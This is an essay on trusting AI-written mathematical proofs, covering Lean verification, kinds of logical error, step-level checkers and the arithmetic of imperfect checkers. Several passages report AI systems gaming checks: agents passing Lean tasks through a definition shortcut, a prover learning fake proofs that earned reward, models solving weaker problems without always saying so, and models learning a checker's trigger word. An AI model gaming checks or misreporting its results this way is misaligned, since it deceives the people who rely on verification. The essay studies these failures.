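Lean divides the work in a similar way. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to a certificate in cryptography. A person, an automated search procedure or an AI finds the proof, and then a small program called the *kernel* checks it. Duede and Davey's unread proof is also no longer hypothetical. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) describes the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code that no human has read through.

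A checker may be transparent to its programmers but not to everyone who relies on it. Most people who hear that Lean has accepted a proof have never studied Lean's kernel. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but describes this as "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman thinks that Lean automates the role of the sceptic, who refuses to accept a claim until the argument leaves no choice, and that a certificate is a poor substitute for being convinced oneself.

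Friedman's objection seems right about most readers, and it limits how widely Burge's account applies. Someone who doesn't understand the checker relies on people who do, much as most people rely on mathematicians for theorems they can't follow. But that reader is trusting the checker and the people who have examined it, so the objection gives no reason to look into how the AI found the proof.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede later wrote about what such a proof lacks. They stress that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, and that in principle anyone can check one without having to trust somebody else. This need not conflict with the earlier paper, because a checker can show that a theorem is true while its users still lack a proof they can understand and discuss.

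### Could the model have learned the wrong rule?

Tanswell and Berg argue that even a highly reliable model's assertion would not amount to mathematical justification. They adapt a puzzle that Saul Kripke developed in 1982 from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. In the puzzle, an operation called *quus* gives the same answers as *plus* until the total passes some enormous number, and different answers after that. If that limit is higher than any total in a model's training data, the data fit quus as well as they fit plus. Success on more examples doesn't settle which operation the model learned, because the limit could always be higher still.

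The difference doesn't have to involve large numbers. In another of Tanswell and Berg's examples, a model gives 2 + 2 = 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5. They argue that a model's outputs could match ordinary mathematics in every case so far and then depart from it. They don't claim that the model consciously follows such a rule, or any rule.

People also learn addition from a limited number of examples, but Tanswell and Berg argue that people share a biology and a culture, and have long experience of agreeing about new cases. Language models lack this background, and they already fail in strange and unpredictable ways. A model's good record therefore makes its next answer probably correct but does not prove it, just as passing the Miller–Rabin test makes it probable, but not certain, that a number is prime.

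How seriously to take this depends partly on the models. Many of Tanswell and Berg's examples of odd failures come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. They say that their argument doesn't depend on models staying unreliable, and even a reliable model could indeed be following a deviant rule. But they also deny that they are raising a general sceptical doubt, so they need to show more than that possibility. They need evidence that models really do go wrong in this way, and the amount of such evidence can change.

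Suppose the model with the faulty rule for line 1,389 writes a proof, and a checker goes through it using ordinary addition. If the proof has 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389, the checker rejects it. But if the proof is only 1,000 lines long, the model never uses the faulty rule. Every sum can then be correct and every step valid, even though a longer proof from the same model might have gone wrong. The induction argument depends only on the steps on the page being valid, so it doesn't matter what steps the model would have written elsewhere.

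The quus argument therefore affects trust in the generator but does not undermine a properly checked proof. Tanswell and Berg nearly say this when they allow that "a proof is a proof" and can provide mathematical justification if people can check it in the traditional way. Their remaining objection is the practical one that people are bad at checking long AI proofs.

The same puzzle can arise when the checker is a language model, because it too has learned from a limited number of examples and may have picked up a slightly wrong idea of what follows from what. Programmers wrote a kernel's rules explicitly, rather than having it learn them from examples. They may have made mistakes, but other people can read the rules and look for errors.

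Tanswell and Berg also worry about AI models that translate ordinary proofs into formal ones. If the translator has a deviant concept, Lean may correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. Even when the theorem is the right one, DeDeo and Duede (2026) emphasise in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that Lean checks only the proof it was given. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four colour theorem, for example, does not fix Kempe's flawed argument from 1879. Likewise, if a model writes a flawed proof in English and a correct one in Lean, the theorem is established but the English proof is still flawed.

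### What the process can still reveal

Even when a proof can be trusted regardless of how it was found, people may want to know how far to trust the model's next answer. Suppose one model's proofs are valid 90% of the time and another's are valid 1% of the time. After a perfect checker removes the invalid proofs, the remaining ones from both models are equally good. But a new, unchecked proof from the first model is 90 times as likely to be valid as one from the second. A reader who sees only the accepted proofs can't tell which model is better without also knowing how many attempts failed.

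This matters for OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical papers in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that around 45% of them came with Lean code. Of the roughly 400 without it, three have already been retracted because of a sign error. Readers who haven't checked one of these papers have to estimate how likely it is to be right. The papers with Lean code are an imperfect guide to the rest, because correct proofs may be easier to formalise than faulty ones. More useful evidence would include the share of attempts that failed and the system's record on similar problems.

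Knowing where a proof came from can also help people understand it. Hadari and Koberda distinguish knowing a result from understanding it, which requires seeing how the ideas depend on one another. Someone can confirm every step of a proof and still not know why its author chose that route. A human author can often say what suggested the approach, which simpler attempts failed and which examples helped. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

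Many mathematicians care more about understanding than about theorems. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the geometer William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." The philosopher Yehuda Rav made a similar point in 1999 by imagining an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while looking for proofs.

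Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that being formalisable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians. Kempe's flawed proof supports the claim that it isn't necessary, since Appel and Haken still used that proof.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) are more critical in *The Industrialization of Noise*, where they call the OpenAI release "industrial pollution". They describe proof as a social process in which people come to believe a theorem only after reading, criticising and using it. They have a good point about attention, since hundreds of dense papers take up time that mathematicians could spend on other work. Their account of how a community accepts theorems is also plausible. But a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion even if nobody reads it, and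 they give no reason to doubt this.

Looking inside the model is unlikely to provide the missing understanding. Hadari and Koberda compare it to trying to understand a person's intellectual life by observing the physical processes in their brain. Reasoning traces may help, but information about how AI systems usually work may be more useful. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI proofs tend to build on basic results where human mathematicians would cite an established shortcut. The paper measures how far back a proof goes for the results it uses, and AI proofs averaged 111.2 on this measure, compared with 86.3 for human proofs. Readers who expect this pattern may find the proofs easier to follow.

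Training may be one reason AI proofs can be hard to read. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that the most important reward in this field is the proof checker's verdict, which is the same for a clear proof as for an illegible one.

Knowing where a proof came from can also suggest where to look for mistakes. Moradifam notes that language models write text that is coherent from sentence to sentence, but not necessarily across a long proof. A referee might therefore check that the proof uses a definition the same way in places many pages apart. In formal proofs, the definitions are also worth checking. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that had 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. Buzzard's blog likewise recommends extra tests for Lean code written by an AI.

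A model rewarded for getting proofs accepted could also learn to exploit bugs in the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says this concern has so far been theoretical. Breitner, who develops software for checking Lean proofs, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Still, knowing that a model was rewarded for satisfying one particular checker is a good reason to run its proof through another.

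## Which errors can survive a check of each step?

A checker who looks at a single step asks whether its conclusion follows from the statements it relies on. This does not test whether those statements are themselves supported, or whether they still apply at that point in the argument. An argument can therefore fail in at least seven ways even when each step looks fine on its own.

| Error | Example | What goes wrong |
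|---|---|---|
| Circular support | x is greater than 5, because x − 2 is greater than 3. And x − 2 is greater than 3, because x is greater than 5. | Each statement supports the other, and nothing else supports either. |
| An assumption used after its case has closed | Suppose n is even. Then n² is a multiple of 4. Now suppose n is odd. Since n² is a multiple of 4, so is n² + 4. | The second case borrows a result that holds only in the first. If n is 3, n² + 4 is 13. |
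| A missing case | If x is positive, x² is positive. If x is negative, x² is positive. So x² is positive for every number x. | x could be 0. |
| A term that changes meaning | Every natural number has a reciprocal. Zero is a natural number. So zero has a reciprocal. | Some mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1 and others at 0. The first line is true only for those who start at 1, and the second only for those who start at 0. |
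| A theorem whose conditions fail | A continuous function on an interval has a largest value. The function 1/x is continuous for x above 0 and up to 1. So it has a largest value there. | The theorem requires the interval to include both endpoints, and this one leaves out 0. |
| An invented lemma | By Harlow's lemma, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. Taking n = 40, we find that 1,681 is prime. | There is no such lemma, and 1,681 is 41 × 41. The formula does give a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a few test cases won't expose it. |
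| A last line weaker than the claim | Claim: some whole number is greater than all the others. Given any n, the number n + 1 is greater. So for every whole number there is a greater one. | The last line is true, but the claim is false. |

A strict checker would reject the last line of the missing-case example because it doesn't follow from the two lines before it. But in a real proof, that line might come ten pages after the cases and read only "this completes the proof".

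Several of these errors have turned up in AI proofs. One question from Abouzaid and colleagues requires a single function that works for every member of a family of representations. In some attempts, the model chose a different function for each member, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. Only some of these attempts included a note that the problem solved was weaker. On another question, models often replaced the polynomials in the problem with related ones that are better known, and so solved a problem that mathematicians had already solved.

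An author can also prove a statement and later use a stronger version of it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, give an example from an AI solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The AI first showed that a certain set cannot contain both a number and its negative. In a later lemma, it treated this as showing that all the set's nonzero members have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second.

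Sometimes one step changes the object that a later step relies on. In one AI proof about smoothing a surface made of flat faces, the model altered the surface near each corner and then applied a second procedure along the edges. That procedure was designed for the original edges, but the changes at the corners had already altered the geometry near those edges. Kempe's two colour swaps failed in much the same way.

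### How often do AI proofs contain each kind of error?

In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 200 proof problems, from middle-school to undergraduate level. The models were OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini, two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3-235B and Doubao 1.5. They date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so they are now old. The best model got just under 60% of the proofs right, and the worst got 14%.

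An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the errors in the faulty proofs. The researchers then repeated the labelling with GPT-5. The percentages below are shares of faulty proofs, averaged over the ten models, and one proof can contain several types of error.

| Type of error | Example | Gemini as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | Proving only one direction of an "if and only if" | 54% | 74% |
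| Logic violation | Concluding that a − c < b − d from a < b and c < d | 44% | 48% |
| Vague argument | Relying on what a picture seems to show | 32% | 64% |
| Hidden assumption | Differentiating a function known only to be continuous | 28% | 65% |
| Invalid construction | Defining 1/x for all numbers, including 0 | 8% | 15% |
| Overgeneralisation | Checking n = 1, 3 and 5, then claiming the result for every n | 7% | 16% |
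| Boundary neglect | Ignoring an endpoint | 7% | 13% |
| Circular reasoning | Using the conclusion as a premise | 5% | 3% |
| Changed target | Proving a weaker statement than the one in the question | 3% | 11% |
| Wrong division into cases | Leaving out functions that change sign | 1% | 4% |

Both judges found that circular reasoning and badly divided cases were rare. Most errors were bad or missing steps, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to check proofs step by step. But these were school and undergraduate problems, and their proofs were mostly short, which leaves less room for distant parts to conflict. Research problems may well be different, since models changed what they were trying to prove on at least two of the ten questions in the first round of First Proof.

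The exact percentages deserve little weight. Guo and colleagues found that the Gemini judge's pass-or-fail verdicts closely agreed with human ones on 240 answers, but they didn't test its labels for types of error in the same way. The same four types are the most common under both judges, but the share of proofs with a hidden assumption more than doubles when GPT-5 is the judge, though Guo and colleagues describe the two judges' results as highly similar.

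Circular reasoning can be hard to spot when it relies on a familiar fact. When asked to prove that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the fact that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. Mathematicians often derive that fact from the inequality the model was supposed to prove.

### Drawing the argument as a graph

Errors between steps are easier to see in a graph, with a point for each statement and an arrow from each statement to those that rely on it. Take a short proof that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n:

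| Line | Statement | Relies on | Open assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every whole number is even or odd | Premise | None |
| 2 | n is even | Assumed for the first case | n is even |
| 3 | n(n + 1) is even | 2 | n is even |
| 4 | n is odd | Assumed for the second case | n is odd |
| 5 | n + 1 is even | 4 | n is odd |
| 6 | n(n + 1) is even | 5 | n is odd |
| 7 | n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n | 1, 3, 6 | None |

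```
2 → 3 ────────┐
1 ────────────┼→ 7
4 → 5 → 6 ────┘
```

Circular support would show up as a loop in the graph. If the author used line 5 in the first case, the last column of the table would show the mistake, because line 5 holds only when n is odd. If the author forgot the odd case, line 7 would depend on lines 1 and 3 alone, which don't imply it.

Barkallah and colleagues use an AI model to rewrite ordinary proofs in a similar form. Each block of the rewritten proof contains its premises, conclusion and reasoning. A graph, which must have no loops, records which blocks use which results. A separate structure records which assumptions each block inherits, such as a definition that applies throughout a section. An AI checker then goes through the blocks. Whenever a block uses another block's result, the checker also tests whether that result's premises hold there.

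This approach is attractive because the checker never has to consider the whole proof at once. The researchers prove that if the blocks are short and there are few layers of assumptions, the amount of text in each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

### When are separate checks enough?

Checking every step separately does establish the claim if the argument as a whole meets six conditions:

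1. The graph has no loops.
2. The argument lists every premise, and all of them are true. For a cited theorem, this includes the conditions under which it applies.
3. Every statement carries the assumptions it depends on, and none of them is still open at the end.
4. Where the argument splits into cases, the cases cover every possibility.
5. Each term and symbol keeps the same meaning throughout.
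6. The last line is identical to the claim.

If there are no loops, we can number the statements so that each comes after everything it relies on. We then read each line together with its open assumptions, so line 5 of the example becomes "if n is odd, then n + 1 is even". The induction argument from the previous section applies to these longer statements, and each is true because the earlier ones are. Line 7 combines the two cases with the premise that there are no others, which leaves no open assumptions. Since line 7 is the claim, the claim is true without any "if".

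*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) contains a similar theorem about proofs in Lean. If Lean has accepted every lemma, everything each lemma relies on is settled, and nobody has added a placeholder or an unapproved axiom, then the target theorem follows from the starting definitions and axioms. The proof of this result again begins by sorting the graph into order. Lean enforces most of the six conditions automatically, but it can't check whether a formal statement matches what the author meant.

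When a proof is written in ordinary language, someone has to work out the graph from the text and may get it wrong. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten proof may differ from the original, so they can have a model compare the two and fix any discrepancies. Even a graph without loops may record only that one lemma relies on another, not whether the second is strong enough to support the first. For this reason, the AI system in *VALG* (2026) examines the planned proof as a whole before it works out the individual steps.

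*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write and check the sections of a long proof separately, and other agents then read the assembled proof from start to finish. These readers look for definitions that have changed along the way, missing cases and a conclusion that doesn't match the original problem. They also check whether the proof relies, without saying so, on a claim that an earlier reviewer disputed. One specific fatal error is enough to reject the proof, so the agents don't decide by majority vote.

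Reading parts of a proof in isolation can also lead to false rejections. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives this as the reason the proof checker OSVerify keeps the full problem and solution in view when checking each part. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that the company had already reviewed internally, though the main conclusions survived revision. Liu helped build the tools that the notes describe.

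It can be hard to tell whether a proof is missing a case. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, an AI judge marked three proofs as faulty because they left out a case about the cube that a more extensive human proof includes. Experts concluded that the three proofs were correct without it.

### Sun's step-by-step checker

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tries to bring ordinary-language proofs closer to these conditions. An AI agent splits a proof into small steps and writes out each one in more detail, keeping the same conclusion and the same route to it. If the agent can't fill in the details, the step may be hiding a gap. The agent sorts everything that a step uses into three groups:

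- Local context consists of statements from the proof itself that are in force at that point. An assumption made for one case drops out when the case ends.
- Outside knowledge consists of substantial results from elsewhere. The agent has to write down each result exactly as the proof uses it, give a proof or a precise source, and explain why it applies.
- Background theory covers routine facts, such as the rule that an even number times any whole number is even, which the example about n(n + 1) used without listing.

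The usual proof that √2 is irrational includes the step "a² is even, so a is even." The local context is that a is a whole number and a² is even. The outside knowledge is that any whole number with an even square is even. The conclusion follows by modus ponens.

Every step starts as *open*. The agent marks a step *verified* only when the detailed version is complete and every outside result has support. It marks a step *flawed* only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it then checks the flaw again. If the second check doesn't confirm the flaw, the step becomes open again. The agent accepts a proof only when every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or goes five consecutive rounds without progress.

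A step that the agent cannot settle therefore counts against the proof. This makes the agent less likely to accept a wrong proof but more likely to reject a correct one. The rules directly address invented lemmas, misapplied theorems and assumptions used where they no longer hold. They are less effective against a proof of the wrong statement, because every step in such a proof can pass the check. For research problems, Barkallah and colleagues add a separate check that the theorem in the proof is the one in the question.

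### How well did it work?

Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs from the first round of First Proof. Experts had judged 11 of them valid and 10 invalid. Sun compared the agent with three simpler methods, two of which, like the agent, ran GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's Codex agent software. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
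|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

All three simpler methods accepted an invalid proof by Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind. The proof relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that mathematicians assign to a shape. Under this rule, a space that covers another exactly twice has twice the other's Euler characteristic. This is true of spaces built from finitely many pieces, but the proof applied a version of it to infinite ones. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the question, gives an infinite example in which both spaces have an Euler characteristic of 1. The proof applied its rule correctly, so a checker could find the error only by questioning the rule.

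Sun's agent failed to verify three valid proofs because they relied on conventions that the text didn't state. One proof assumed that a group was linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. Specialists take this for granted in that setting, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The other two proofs divided by numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed those numbers to be zero, but experts know that in practice they are positive. By the six conditions above, all three proofs had unlisted premises, so the agent had found real omissions. It later verified the first proof when Sun supplied the missing assumption and a sketch of the reference solution.

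This is weak evidence that Sun's particular method is better than simpler ones. It comes from one author and a small, hand-picked set of proofs. Sun's agent caught one more invalid proof than the plain sentence-by-sentence check but misjudged one more valid proof, so both got the same number of verdicts right. Much of the benefit may simply come from making a model go slowly. The abstract of a later version, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, is more cautious, with "suggests" in place of "demonstrates" in its description of the comparison.

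Sun got better results than all of these with a still simpler method, which was to ask Gemini 3.1 Pro to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Its verdict was right for all 21 proofs. Sun suspects that the model had seen First Proof material in training, which is plausible because the problems and expert comments were public. Sun discarded runs of the other methods if their logs showed contact with such material, but that could not remove anything GPT-5.4 had learned in training.

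Rejecting ten invalid proofs out of ten also doesn't show that the agent never misses one. A checker that misses one invalid proof in ten would still catch all ten about 35% of the time. Sun also ran the agent ten times on a shortened version of the Aletheia proof, with the linearity assumption added, and it missed the error once. In the other runs it stopped at the right step, but when it called the step flawed, its reason was that the step contradicted something earlier in the proof. That is a poor reason to reject a step in a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach a contradiction.

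## How much doubt remains when the checker can make mistakes?

A valid step cannot lead from a truth to a falsehood, but a checker can mistakenly pass an invalid step. The philosopher David Hume raised this problem for human reasoners in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* (1739). He granted that the rules of mathematics are certain, but argued that people apply them with fallible minds, so anyone who finishes a calculation should also consider how often they have made mistakes before.

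Hume thought the doubt that remains after checking grows with the length and intricacy of the work. Any long sum breaks down into additions of two numbers. If each small addition were completely certain, the total would be too. Nobody is completely certain of a very long sum, so even the small additions must be slightly uncertain.

Millican (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, gives the example of someone who solves quadratic equations correctly 95% of the time and will lose £1,000 if their latest answer is wrong. They could reasonably pay up to £50 to insure against that loss, however convincing their working looks.

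Hume then went much further, arguing that the estimate of one's own reliability is also a judgment, so it needs a correction for possible error, and that correction needs another. In his view, each new doubt weakens the original belief, until nothing is left of it after endless corrections. He thought it followed logically that we should give up all our beliefs, though he didn't think anyone could actually live that way.

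The usual reply is that a reliability estimate can be too low as well as too high. If the person's true success rate is equally likely to be 93% or 97%, the chance that the next answer is right is still 95%. Millican adds that there is no good reason to keep assessing one's estimates, because confidence in a calculation should depend on one's record at calculations, not on one's record at estimating that record. A quantity can also keep shrinking without approaching zero. If you remove a quarter of a cake, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on forever, half the cake remains.

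*Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called Hume's reasoning "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". This criticism is fair only of the part about endless corrections. The first part of the argument still holds, and it leaves a definite amount of doubt that one can try to estimate.

### The preface paradox and fixable proofs

A writer may believe every sentence in their long book and still apologise in the preface for the mistakes that must remain. David Makinson described this *preface paradox* in 1965. Both attitudes can be reasonable, even though they seem to conflict, because small doubts add up over many claims. A writer who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 unrelated claims should be only 37% sure that all of them are true.

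Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that if one step in a thousand is wrong, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to have failed.

Mathematicians nevertheless trust some very long proofs, partly because most errors are easy to repair. Tanswell and Berg call a proof *fixable* if experts could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. Strictly speaking, a text with an invalid step isn't yet a proof, so a "fixable proof" is a text that experts could easily turn into one.

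We can be more confident that any errors in a proof are fixable if many specialists have studied and used the theorem, because one of them would probably have noticed a serious error by now. This reason for confidence doesn't apply to a new AI proof, because specialists haven't yet studied or used it.

### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose each step a generator writes has a 2% chance of being bad, independent of the other steps. Then the chance that a 100-step proof has no bad steps is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

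Now suppose a checker catches 90% of bad steps and passes every good one. Of all steps, 98% are good and pass, and 0.2% are bad but still pass. A step that passes is therefore good with probability 0.98/0.982, or about 99.8%. The checker accepts a proof only if every step passes, so an accepted 100-step proof is valid with probability (0.98/0.982)¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

In general, if b is the share of bad steps, m is the share of bad steps the checker misses, and n is the number of steps, then

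P(wholly valid, given acceptance) = [(1 − b) / (1 − b + bm)]ⁿ.

| Number of steps | Wholly valid before checking | Wholly valid if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 600 million | 13% |

The checker would hardly ever accept a 1,000-step proof from this generator, because it would nearly always catch at least one of the 20 or so bad steps. Someone would then have to repair the steps it flagged. If every repair worked, 0.2% of the steps would still be bad, and the whole proof would be valid about 14% of the time. For an accepted 1,000-step proof to be 99% likely to be valid, the checker would have to catch about 99.95% of bad steps.

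These figures treat all bad steps as equally serious. If experts could easily repair nine out of ten of them, an unchecked 100-step proof would have an 82% chance of being fixable, though only a 13% chance of being wholly valid.

The calculation assumes that bad steps occur independently, and that the checker's misses do too, but real errors tend to cluster. *LeanSide* (2026) describes an expert review of 137 proofs from user studies with students, containing 1,038 correct steps and 117 wrong ones. About 10% of the steps were wrong, and the proofs averaged eight or nine steps each, so independent errors would leave roughly 40% of the proofs without a wrong step. The review found that 58% had none, although some of those were incomplete. The formula can therefore overestimate the chance that a proof contains a wrong step when the errors are concentrated in a few proofs.

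### Why approval means less on a hard problem

The same kind of arithmetic applies to whole proofs. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 candidate proofs and 1% of them are correct. A checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, so it accepts 90 of the 100 correct proofs and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 90 of the 585 accepted proofs, about 15%, are correct.

If p is the share of candidates that are correct, t is the share of correct candidates the checker accepts, and f is the share of wrong candidates it accepts, then

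P(correct, given acceptance) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

On a very hard problem, few attempts succeed, so p is low and acceptance means less. The checker in the example can be equally good at its job in every row of this table:

| Candidates that are correct | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The earlier conclusion that it doesn't matter how an argument was found assumed that every step was valid. If the checker can accept invalid steps, the generator's record on similar problems is useful evidence about whether this proof is valid.

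A checker's overall accuracy can also be misleading. The checker in the example gives the right verdict about 95% of the time. A program that rejected every proof would be right 99% of the time but would never find a correct one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* proposes a more useful measure, the number of accepted proofs an expert has to read for each correct one. For the checker in the example, that number is 6.5. Reducing false acceptances from 5% to 1% would lower it to 2.1, whereas accepting every correct proof would lower it only to about 6.

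An AI checker can pass many wrong answers on to human reviewers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind test of the agent Aletheia on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia's own AI checker passed 212 of the answers, and mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of the 63 solved a misread or badly stated version of the problem, and only 13 answered the question Erdős had intended. AI systems have improved greatly since that test in December 2025, but people also give them harder problems, which lowers p again.

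Some checkers do much better. An and colleagues tested their system QED on 18 research projects. Its checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 verdicts. This is encouraging, but even if 16% of the proofs it accepts were wrong, 17 in a row would be correct about 5% of the time. QED also solved only five of the projects, so several of the 17 proofs were probably of the same result, which weakens the evidence further.

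### What happens after many attempts

One way to deal with a low success rate is to generate many proofs and keep one that the checker accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how well this works. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and let s be the chance that it is accepted at all. If the user makes N independent attempts and picks an accepted one at random, the chance of ending up with a correct proof is

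(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the success rate levels off at a/s, the share of accepted proofs that are correct. With the same generator and checker as before, that share is 15.4%.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | At least one wrong proof is accepted | The chosen proof is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | 15.3% |
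| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 15.4% |

After 1,000 attempts, at least one proof is almost certainly correct, but the user has only a 15.4% chance of picking a correct one. The problem is worse if the conjecture is false, because every proof is then wrong and the checker still has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one in 100 attempts.

Extra attempts don't by themselves make an accepted proof less trustworthy. If p is 1%, the figure is 15.4% whether the proof came on the first attempt or the hundredth. But users rarely know p, and a long run of rejections suggests it is low.

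Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found that the more attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted its solution to a mathematics problem, the more likely the accepted solution was to be wrong. Human experts judged 28% of accepted solutions wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two AI judges' ratings showed the same trend but identified at most about half as many errors, so using them to audit the checker would have overstated its accuracy.

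Real problems also differ in difficulty, which limits what more attempts can achieve. Iyengar examined answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to 128 competition problems. The model averaged 27% correct. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With thousands of attempts, it produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

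### Selecting for the errors a checker misses

The wrong proofs that pass a checker mostly contain the kinds of error that the checker is bad at catching, so they are not a random sample of wrong proofs.

Suppose 90% of wrong proofs contain an obvious error and 10% contain a subtle one. The checker misses 1% of the obvious errors and 41% of the subtle ones. Overall it accepts 5% of wrong proofs, as before, but 82% of the wrong proofs it accepts contain a subtle error.

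Now suppose that developers train the generator to imitate the proofs the checker accepted. The share of correct proofs could rise from 1% to 15%. But 82% of the remaining wrong proofs would now contain subtle errors, and the checker would accept about 34% of wrong proofs instead of 5%. Its old error rate no longer applies because the proofs it judges have changed, even though the checker hasn't.

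A generator can also become harder to check just by becoming more capable. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming exercises whose original tests were incomplete. Those tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early, weak model, and 31% of wrong programs from GPT-4o.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults to an answer checker. They then trained small models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, rewarding the answers the checker accepted. When the checker's verdicts were wrong at random, the models learned more slowly than with an accurate checker but ended up about as good. When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, the models learned to include that word.

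The effect depended on the word. When it was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but they stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they wrote imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number as its output, and their accuracy fell to almost zero. Early in training, the word had seldom appeared, so the checker's initial rate of false acceptance was very low and gave little warning.

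Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that a checker's error rate usually matters less than whether the generator can learn to trigger its errors. In one of those studies, a model trained with 40% of its questions marked the wrong way round still scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when trained without those errors. But even random errors are not always harmless, since a different model collapsed at 30%.

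Formal proof has had this problem too. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a model for writing Lean proofs, reports that gaps in the training checks let the model earn rewards for fake proofs, and that it became good at producing them. The paper also reports that stricter checks on the submitted code largely stopped this.

### Why a second check may add little

Hume observed that mathematicians grow more confident in a proof each time they reread it, and more confident still when their friends approve of it. How much confidence a new check should add depends on whether it could catch errors that earlier checks missed.

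The checker that misses 1% of obvious errors and 41% of subtle ones can be run a second time on the proofs it accepted. Most of the wrong proofs left have subtle errors, so it accepts about 34% of them again, and only 33% of the proofs that pass twice are correct. If its second verdict were independent of the first, it would accept 5% of the remaining wrong proofs, the same rate as on the first run, and 77% of the proofs that passed twice would be correct.

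Different AI models often miss the same errors as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For k judges, the number of effective independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

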